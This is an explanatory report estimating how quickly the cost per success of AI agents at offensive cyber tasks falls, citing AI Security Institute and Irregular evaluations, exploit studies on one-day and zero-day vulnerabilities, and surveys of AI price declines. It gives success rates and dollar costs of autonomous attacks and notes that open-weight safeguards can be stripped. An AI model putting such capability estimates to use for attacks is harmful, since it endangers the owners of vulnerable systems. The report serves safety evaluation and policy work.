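# How fast AI hacking capability gets cheaper, and when to assess it

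## What exactly is being projected?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also work as agents. Given a goal and some software tools, an agent runs commands, reads the output and chooses what to try next, and it can continue for hours. Since early 2024, researchers have measured how well such agents attack computer systems, nearly always in sealed test environments. Most of these studies report how often a model succeeds, but far fewer report what a success costs, which determines who can afford to keep trying.

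The quantity being projected is the average cost, in dollars, of getting some available model to succeed once at a fixed offensive task. The price of any given level of AI performance falls several-fold a year. If attacks follow the same trend, an attack that costs hundreds of dollars in model fees today will cost a few dollars in a few years, even if models gain no new capabilities. This matters to the companies and governments that decide when a model needs closer safety testing, because an attack that looks too expensive to worry about may soon become affordable.

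### Tokens and their prices

Providers bill for the use of a model in tokens, which are small chunks of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token is about three quarters of a word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include the hidden "reasoning tokens" that many models produce before they answer. Output costs more than input, and cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and kept, costs much less than either.

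Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, points out that OpenAI charges the same for input and output on its rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

"Price per token" is therefore a blended price that depends on the job. An agent re-reads its own history at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are repeated input. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. That is about 85 cents per million tokens, and the price is presumably this low because most of the tokens came from the cache. OpenAI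 warns that a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, since models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job.

### Attempts, budgets and test tasks

An attempt is one run at a task. It ends when the model succeeds, gives up or hits a limit the tester has set. That limit is usually a token budget, the most tokens the model may use in that attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens on short exercises and up to 100 million on long ones. The institute deliberately keeps the cap on short exercises low so that results stay comparable over the years.

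The short exercises, called narrow cyber tasks, are self-contained problems that each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. AISI's suite has 96 of them at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge to tasks that require ten or more years of experience.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. These ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a cost measured there is probably a lower bound for a comparable attack on a well-defended company.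 A cost measured on a narrow task covers only one component of an attack.

Cost and access also depend on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model runs only through its developer's service, and the developer sets the price, watches for misuse and can cut a customer off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on private machines, paying only for computing. AISI notes that users can often strip out an open-weight model's safeguards. A closed model's list price is therefore what an approved customer pays, and an attacker whom the developer refuses cannot buy at that price.

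### Cost per success

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of new models for developers such as OpenAI, proposed the measure that ties these pieces together. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines expected cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Written out by its parts:

cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ success rate

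If every attempt has the same independent chance *s* of working, one success takes 1/*s* attempts on average, which is why the calculation divides by *s*.

An attempt that uses 15 million tokens at a blended price of $2 per million costs $30. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a success costs $300 on average. That average falls to $150 if the price per token halves, if a better model needs only half the tokens, or if it succeeds one time in five. All three changes together bring it down to $37.50. The original $300 is only an average. Someone who keeps trying at those odds has a better-than-even chance of success after seven attempts ($210), but needs 22 attempts ($660) for a 90% chance.

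Irregular's examples show that success rate and cost can give very different impressions of danger. On one cryptography challenge, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, which sounds close to failure, but at $3.81 a run, each success cost $224. On a harder challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The successful runs there cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit. Estimating the cost of the attack from successful runs alone would therefore understate it by a factor of more than 100.

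If no attempt succeeds, the formula gives no result. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely sign of a limit on what the model can do. It asks testers to state how much they spent before stopping, because a task unsolved after $10,000 is a different finding from one abandoned after $2.

The terms can change separately from one model to the next. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cost per attempt were unchanged, this would make a success 2.2 times cheaper. On a different suite, built on real software and devices, Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper when Irregular assumed identical token prices for both models, so that saving came from how Astra used tokens. A newer model does not always lower the cost per success. In Irregular's *Assessing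 GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol's cost per success was similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or slightly higher.

### The budget changes the answer

Cost per success also depends on when the tester stops an attempt. In early 2026, AISI and Irregular ran some of their private tasks with unusually large limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (agent steps). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that cost per success on difficult challenges fell and then rose as the budget grew.

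The cost per success falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, because attempts cut off too early almost never succeed and a larger budget lets some of them finish. Past a certain point, most attempts that were going to succeed already have. In the remaining runs, the model has usually made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it cannot solve, so extra budget only prolongs them and the cost per success rises. The lowest point of this U-shaped curve marks the budget at which a success with that model costs least.

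The attempts were inexpensive. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run capped at 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few of the hardest.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) independently measured the rising side of the curve. It tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash on Cybench, a public set of 39 security exercises, with a spending cap of $2.10 per attempt, then used the same runs to calculate what the results would have been with a cap of $0.80. The higher cap raised the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and the cost per solved exercise from $1.03 to $1.45. By the paper's totals, the additional solves cost about $4.60 each. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should pay for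 them, but an attacker with plenty of easier targets would stop earlier.

Two cost figures are therefore comparable in a projection only if each is from near the bottom of its own curve. Otherwise, a change in budget can look like a change in price.

### The projection

The standard way to project a falling cost is to assume that it shrinks by the same factor every year:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ fᵗ

Here C₀ is today's cost per success, *t* is the time in years and *f* is the annual decline factor, the number of times cheaper the task becomes in one year. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *f*, or about 8.3 ÷ ln *f*.

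| Annual decline factor *f* | Halving time | $300 per success, one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | $150 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | $100 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | $60 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | $30 |

C(t) is the lowest cost of a success at date t, across all models available then and all budgets they could be run at. The task stays fixed, but the model can change from one date to the next.

The cost is a product of separate terms, so *f* is too. If token prices fall threefold in a year, token use per attempt falls by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate doubles, the cost falls ninefold. But the success rate can't exceed 100%. If a task succeeds one time in ten today, better reliability can make it at most ten times cheaper, and any further fall has to come from token use and prices. Assuming a constant *f* therefore means assuming something about several trends at once, at least one of which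 has a limit.

Errors in the starting figure, C₀, have a limited effect because they shift every projected date by the same amount. If C₀ is too high by a factor of *f*, every date comes out exactly one year late. Errors in *f*, however, compound with each further year.

### Where the idea came from

This calculation predates Irregular's name for it. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (February 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues calculated the cost of attacks by OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 test websites. An attempt cost $4.19 on average and 42.7% of attempts succeeded, which gave $9.81 per website hacked, against an estimated $80 for a human analyst. They expected the cost to fall. The sites were not equally vulnerable, however. If they had been, five attempts at each should have broken about 94% of them, but GPT-4 broke 73%. It never succeeded on the other four sites, so a cost per success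 can't be calculated for them.

Two months later the same group studied one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that remain unpatched on some systems. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the published descriptions of 15 such flaws. An average attempt used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, which cost $3.52 at the time, when prices were $10 and $30 per million tokens. Since 40% of attempts succeeded, each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. They compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour, and stressed that the labour figure was a rough estimate. They expected GPT-4's costs to fall because those of the older GPT-3.5 had fallen more than threefold in a year.

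GPT-4 is long obsolete and the estimate is now of historical interest, but its token counts are still useful for comparing prices. At Fable 5.2's list prices, without caching, the same number of tokens would cost $2.84. The price of the best available model has hardly changed in more than two years, but performance that once required the best model has become cheap.

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) made the first explicit forecast for this kind of agent. The paper covers the harder case in which the agent has no description of the flaw. GPT-4 cost $4.39 a run and $24.40 per success, while the open-weight Llama 3.1 cost $0.30 a run but never succeeded. The revised version predicts that agents at the level of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, will become three to six times cheaper within one to two years. That means the cost would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 6 each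 year, halving in anywhere from under five months to more than a year.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) made the economic argument for caring about the trend. In its simple model, the value of an attack to a criminal is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing the attack. Human labour keeps preparation expensive, so criminals concentrate on software with millions of users. As models get cheaper, attacks that lose money today, such as those on software with few users, eventually become profitable. As evidence that prices fall this far, the paper cites GPT-4o mini, a small model that was more precise than the original GPT-4 on a text-search task and cost a hundredth as much.

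In a caution about its own metric, Irregular said that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. It offered no measurement to support this tenfold decline.

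## How fast has the price of a fixed level of AI performance fallen?

Published estimates for AI in general range from under 2x to 900x a year, and one way of averaging one dataset gives 32,000x. Irregular's tenfold decline falls within this range. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and over which months, so the estimates contradict each other less than they seem to. Some suit a projection of attack costs much better than others.

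### The cheapest-model method

Most of the estimates use some version of the same procedure. The researcher picks a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models, and a score on it to hold fixed. For each date, the researcher finds the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score. The result is a series of falling prices, in which a new model appears only if it undercuts every earlier model that was good enough. Because the prices fall by factors, the researcher takes their logarithms and fits a straight line:

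ln P(t) = a − b × t

Here P(t) is the lowest price at time *t*, in years, and the annual decline factor is *f* = e^b.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, applied the method in 2025 to six benchmarks and about three years of prices, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One of its series starts from the score of the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33%, and these models successively became the cheapest way to do at least as well:

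| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Epoch's published figure of a 40-fold fall per year comes from a line fitted to the prices. Using only the first and last actual prices in the same data gives about 27-fold per year. The price fell unevenly, dropping 46-fold in under three months of early 2024 and then hardly changing for seven months.

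Across all its benchmarks and scores, Epoch found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year. The 900x figure is for the level GPT-4o had reached on GPQA Diamond at its release in May 2024. It is based on four models over seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Extrapolating the fitted line to a full year gives 900x. The 9x figure is for an older and lower level of performance, that of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of short programming problems, tracked for 18 months. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls had all happened in the most recent year and might not last.

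### From the price of a token to the cost of a score

Epoch's 2025 figures are all prices per token, so they don't account for how many tokens a model needs. This became a serious problem in late 2024, when developers began selling reasoning models, whose hidden working adds many tokens to each answer. Later researchers therefore tracked the cost of running the whole test, which they calculated by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used.

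Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper first posted in November 2025, did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They took the lowest price on offer for each model from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. In place of a separate line for each score, they fitted one equation per benchmark:

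log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit of a score *s* is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is hardest to gain. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost between models with equal scores. The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. The estimated cost of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year, with much more uncertainty for SWE-bench Verified, which had data on 19 models, than for GPQA Diamond, which had data on 93. Including the excluded models made the estimated decline smaller by almost a factor of two.

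Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is so far below Epoch's. They counted tokens, they started a year later and so missed the early price cuts, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by 3x to 18x a year over the same period. A tester who always runs the latest model can therefore pay more each year even as the cost of last year's performance falls.

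Programming tests have shown faster declines. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and gets five tries to improve it. The analysis tracks the cheapest model at each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, month by month from mid-2023 to August 2025. If the price halves every two months, it falls 64x a year. The estimated halving time ranges from 1.67 to 2.37 months, or from about 146x a year down to 33x, depending on whether the regression attributes the scatter to cost, time or both. On a second programming benchmark, Aider Polyglot, where the data cover little more than a year, the same three fits range from 1.03 to 2.43 months, or from about 3,200x a year down to 31x.

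The raw WeirdML costs appear to have fallen more slowly. The cost of reaching many accuracy levels fell more than 100-fold over the two years, an average of more than 10-fold a year. The analysis applied mid-2025 prices to older models, which matters mainly for open-weight models because competing hosts may have cut their prices after release.

A single expensive model can greatly distort these fits. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, at a series of minimum scores. The median decline across those scores was 73x a year, but an average that gave the most weight to the tightest-fitting lines was 32,000x. Ruiloba Portilla traced this to the line for scores of 20 and above, which starts with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model.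 o1 had a very high price per token and used a very large number of tokens, so almost every later model was much cheaper to run. Without that line, the weighted average is 27x.

The same index shows that annualising a short series is risky. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, tracks the cost per task of reaching one score, which fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August. At that pace, the cost would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year, but the post's own figure for a full year is about 30-fold.

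The broadest recent estimate is also from Epoch. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold annual drop. For each score, the method finds the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. That can be a strong model on a low reasoning setting, which a list of token prices would not show.

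*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that AI became 7x to 10x cheaper a year on game puzzles and 16x to 19x cheaper on mathematics problems. In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025, with a model from OpenAI's o3 series, to $0.0004 less than 18 months later, with GPT-5.6 Luna. That 725-fold fall works out at about 80x a year, six times the average rate. The averages also hide long pauses. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

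### New levels get cheaper fastest

Roodman's 13x is an average over levels of performance that models reached at different times, and the cost of a level falls much faster when models have only recently reached it. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached level falls 66% a quarter (75x annualized). Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter (4.7x annualized).

The published summary gives only those two points. If the logarithmic rate declines evenly between them, a level becomes about 37x cheaper in its first year and 9x cheaper in its second, or about 350x over the two years. A constant 13x would give only 169x. If the rate then holds at 4.7x, the constant 13x projection catches up late in the third year, and its cost estimates are too low after that. A single value of *f* therefore underestimates how fast a new capability gets cheaper and overestimates it for an old one.

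Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode. Some of the early drop in price may also come from how the series begins. The first model to reach a new score is usually a developer's largest and most expensive, built to get the highest score possible rather than to reach that score cheaply. The first smaller model to match it then produces a huge price drop that no later model can repeat. The o1 problem in Ruiloba Portilla's data is an extreme case.

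Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern but sorted their data by score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31x a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7x. They think different technical or economic forces may be at work in more capable models. But the high scores are also more recent, so it is hard to tell whether difficulty or age explains the difference. Projections depend on which it is. If it is age, the price decline of a capability now getting cheaper at 75x a year will slow by itself, but if it is difficulty, a hard task could keep getting cheaper quickly for longer.

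### Prices across the whole market

Economists who build price indices get much lower numbers. Instead of following the cheapest model at one score, a quality-adjusted index asks how the price of a given amount of capability has changed across everything on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, joined 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale that combines 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated this equation in rolling 13-month windows:

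log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

The term β is the price premium for extra capability, and the monthly terms δ track how the price changes when capability is held constant. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year. Their average capability also rose, by enough to raise the price by 0.58 log points a year at the premium β. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 log points a year, which leaves e^−0.51, or 60%, of the price after a year. The annual decline factor is 1.7x, with a 95% interval from 1.1x to 2.4x.

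Zhu's first version, in August 2026, reported a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or 2.1x, and no fall in the price per completed task. The November revision changed both results. August 2026 was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the apparent drop that month reflected the change of source. Zhu also withdrew the finding about completed tasks, which had applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months. Some of the revised per-task series show the cost rising and others show it falling, and all of their intervals include no change, so they don't establish whether the cost of a completed task fell, rose or stayed the same.

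The low per-token estimate has held up better, but it also has weaknesses. It ranged from 1.4x to 2.4x, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the capability scale and which benchmarks anchored the scale. Half of the index's total decline came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. In a subset of 56 models with usage data for 2025, the decline was much steeper, at about 7x a year, or about 22x when models were weighted by the number of tokens people bought.

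Other indices also show prices falling by single-digit factors each year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers, and finds that the quality-adjusted price falls about 70% a year, or 3.3x. Zhu calculates that an earlier OECD index, which also covers other kinds of AI model, fell by 0.88 log points a year, or 2.4x, from March 2023 to January 2025.

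Both papers find that almost all of the decline comes from new models, which offer more capability for about the same money or the same capability for much less. Developers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. Zhu tracked individual models from month to month and found that their prices fell only 7% a year. Zhang and colleagues found no fall in the posted prices of continuing models once they weighted them by use.

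### Why the estimates disagree

Token use accounts for some of the spread. When reasoning models arrived, token use rose, so the cost of a task fell more slowly than the price of a token. The cost of a task can also fall faster than the price of a token, when a newer model needs fewer tokens to reach an old score. The choice of unit does not always change the estimate much. Ruiloba Portilla compares the 73x fall in the cost of running the whole index with an earlier estimate of 82x per token.

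The difference between the cheapest model and the market average is only a limited explanation for the rest. A buyer who needs one adequate model can take the best offer, while an index also counts hundreds of models that no bargain hunter would choose. But Zhu found that even the lowest prices fell slowly. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell 1.6x a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3x a year.

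The difference in dates probably explains more of the gap. Epoch's 2025 series end in the winter of 2024–25, when models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond already cost only 12 to 18 cents per million tokens. Zhu's data start in January 2025, after that drop. Because per-token prices were already so low, later savings may have come largely from using fewer tokens, which Roodman's method captures but list prices can't. That would explain why the price fell about 2x per token but 13x per question, though nobody has tested this directly. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind Roodman's estimate, too few to confirm or contradict that estimate.

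Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline. Six of the nine anchor benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of newer models. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models stayed almost identical, but the estimated price decline slowed from 1.7x to 1.4x a year under the main method and from 2.4x to 1.5x under another. A price series based on the cheapest model at each level has the same weakness, possibly in a worse form, because one small, cheap model that had effectively been trained on the questions would set the price for the whole level.

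### Which estimate fits cost per success?

| Source | Data and period | Unit | Annual decline factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Six benchmarks, about three years to early 2025 | Price per token, cheapest model | 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Three benchmarks, April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running the benchmark, best-value models | 5x to 10x |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | WeirdML, mid-2023 to August 2025 | Cost per task, cheapest model | About 64x (33x to 146x) |
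| Ruiloba Portilla | Artificial Analysis index, to mid-2026 | Cost of running the index, cheapest model | 73x median; 27x or 32,000x weighted |
| Roodman | Five benchmarks, since 2023 | Cost of reaching a score, cheapest route | 13x (75x when new, 4.7x after two years) |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenRouter, February 2024 to October 2026 | Quality-adjusted price per token, whole market | About 3.3x |
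| Zhu | Posted prices, January 2025 to July 2026 | Quality-adjusted price per token, whole market | 1.7x (1.1x to 2.4x) |

The cost of reaching a fixed score is the closest measure to cost per success, because when the success rate is fixed, the cost per correct answer falls at the same rate as the cost per question. The price per token would fall at that rate only if token use and success rates stayed constant, but they change.

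Tracking the price of a fixed score still leaves out an attacker's option of running a cheaper, weaker model repeatedly. Suppose one model scores 75% at 30 cents a question, and another scores 25% at 2 cents. A price series for 75% performance excludes the second model, even though each of its correct answers costs 8 cents, compared with 40 cents for the first. The weaker model is cheaper for someone who can make many attempts and tell when one has worked, provided it can solve the task at all.

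*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) measures this quantity directly, as the expected cost of one correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues quote its declines for two mathematics tests: 24.5x a year on the easier MATH-500 and 3.23x on AIME 2024. These results are too far apart to support a general rate. Of the estimates with broader data, those of Gundlach and colleagues (5x to 10x) and Roodman (13x) are in nearly the right unit, so Irregular's tenfold example is a reasonable middle value. Roodman's age pattern suggests that the price falls more than tenfold in the first year after models reach a capability.

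## What drives the fall, and can it continue?

A projection that costs will fall tenfold a year assumes that the factors making AI cheaper will persist. Cheaper computing, more efficient models and software, lower token use and competition between providers have all contributed. Their effects differ in size, and some could reverse.

### How much each cause contributes

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by analyzing open-weight models separately. A company with a closed model can charge far more than the model costs to run, so its price may drop just because a rival appears. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep the lowest price close to the running cost. The yearly fall in open-weight prices is therefore an estimate of how fast running costs fall. Dividing it by the yearly gain from cheaper computing leaves the part that comes from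 better models and software.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| More efficient models and software | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Competition | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| All three multiplied | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The competition figures are the decline for all models divided by the decline for open-weight models. Token use has no separate row because the efficiency figure already includes it.

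Efficiency contributes a little over 3x a year on both tests, while competition adds almost nothing on one and 2.5x on the other. The 90% interval for efficiency is wide, from 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4x to 7.9x on AIME. These figures cover only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the efficiency gain shrinks to 1.9x on AIME and disappears on GPQA Diamond. The higher figures are more relevant because an attacker would choose among the best-value models, but they rest on only 30 to 35 price points per test.

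The hardware figure is also open to question, though it has little effect on the result. Gundlach and colleagues assume that computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43x, but the estimate they cite is a 30% gain in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain at 49% a year since 2023. Any of these figures gives an efficiency gain of between 3.1x and 3.6x.

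*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes slightly more than 100% of the decline in token costs to software and model design, and −0.9% to chips. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Du finds the fastest productivity gains during 2024, when cheaper chips could contribute little.

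Raw computing power may also understate how much new hardware adds to the capacity for running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

### Why newer models cost less to run

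In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues identify the number of active parameters as the main influence on running cost. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses to produce a given token. The chip must fetch the active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so halving their number roughly halves the work per token.

Developers have found several ways to reduce that number without losing much performance. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the output of a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Du cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which reduces computation per token 18-fold.

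Providers can also cut costs by changing how they run a model rather than the model itself. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples the speed of writing output but doesn't speed up reading input, so the overall gain is closer to 1.6x to 2x.

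### Fewer tokens for the same result

The clearest example of falling token use comes from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score on its low setting with about 5 million. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year.

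The example covers only two models from one developer on one benchmark, so it can't show how often a task gets cheaper while the price per token goes up.

Part of the saving comes from training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. A stronger model may also get more done with each token. Both savings have limits, because a model still has to read the problem and write an answer, and an agent has to carry out each step of its task.

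### Does progress depend on costlier runs?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent gains in AI come largely from spending more each time a model runs. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the late-2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. For three benchmarks, he plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the tokens it used and read off what it would have scored with as few tokens as Sonnet 3.5. He attributed any improvement at that point to better training and the rest to longer output. Longer output accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, 82% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 92% on AIME. Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 to achieve these gains.

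Developers might avoid that cost by using more reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models, which rewards a model for solving practice problems. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that this is poor value. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 shows AIME scores rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computing per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, matching the first gain through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more of it. Early increases cost little because reinforcement learning began as roughly 1% of the training bill. Once it makes up half the bill, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5.

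In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord then used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, to estimate what agents cost for work that takes a human software engineer an hour. Each model's lowest cost ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of what o3 could do, its cost reached $350, compared with $120 for the human. Ord warned that the o3 figures relied on estimated prices and might be several times too high. The method probably overstates costs as well, because it divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks a model solves by the length of a medium one.

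Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in the article with the FrontierMath example, accepting that a new capability often needs long and expensive runs but doubting that it stays expensive. Every model in Ord's agent analysis was state of the art when it came out, so the analysis can't show what the same performance cost a year later. Denain estimates that this cost falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. At the faster rate, a software job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

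Denain also considers the 10,000x figure shaky, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better training methods can also steepen the slope. In one much smaller-scale study, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one.

Both arguments can be right, because Ord mostly describes the cost of first reaching a new level of capability, while Denain mostly describes the cost of that same level later. Ord himself writes that users would have to wait for costs to come down. If new attack capabilities depend on ever longer runs, they will start out more expensive and take longer to become cheap.

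Ord's figures suggest one way the fall in cost could slow. He finds that ten times more reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times more tokens. This would explain why o3 needs about three times as many tokens as the later GPT-5 to perform equally well on two benchmarks. Developers have been paying once, in training, to save tokens on every later run. If the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the entire training bill, they will have to find further savings elsewhere.

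### Chip rents rose in autumn 2026

Demand for chips can outrun supply, and many chip rents rose in autumn 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). In November, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing long leases on its older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, while the price of tokens kept falling. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) reported this in *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

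Advertised rents are higher than what customers pay. For the H100, a Hopper chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median asking price of $3.53 in mid-October, 29% above the index of actual transactions. By late November, rents were also moving in different directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour and rising that week, and the B300, also Blackwell, at $10.85 and falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers and several weeks of falling rents.

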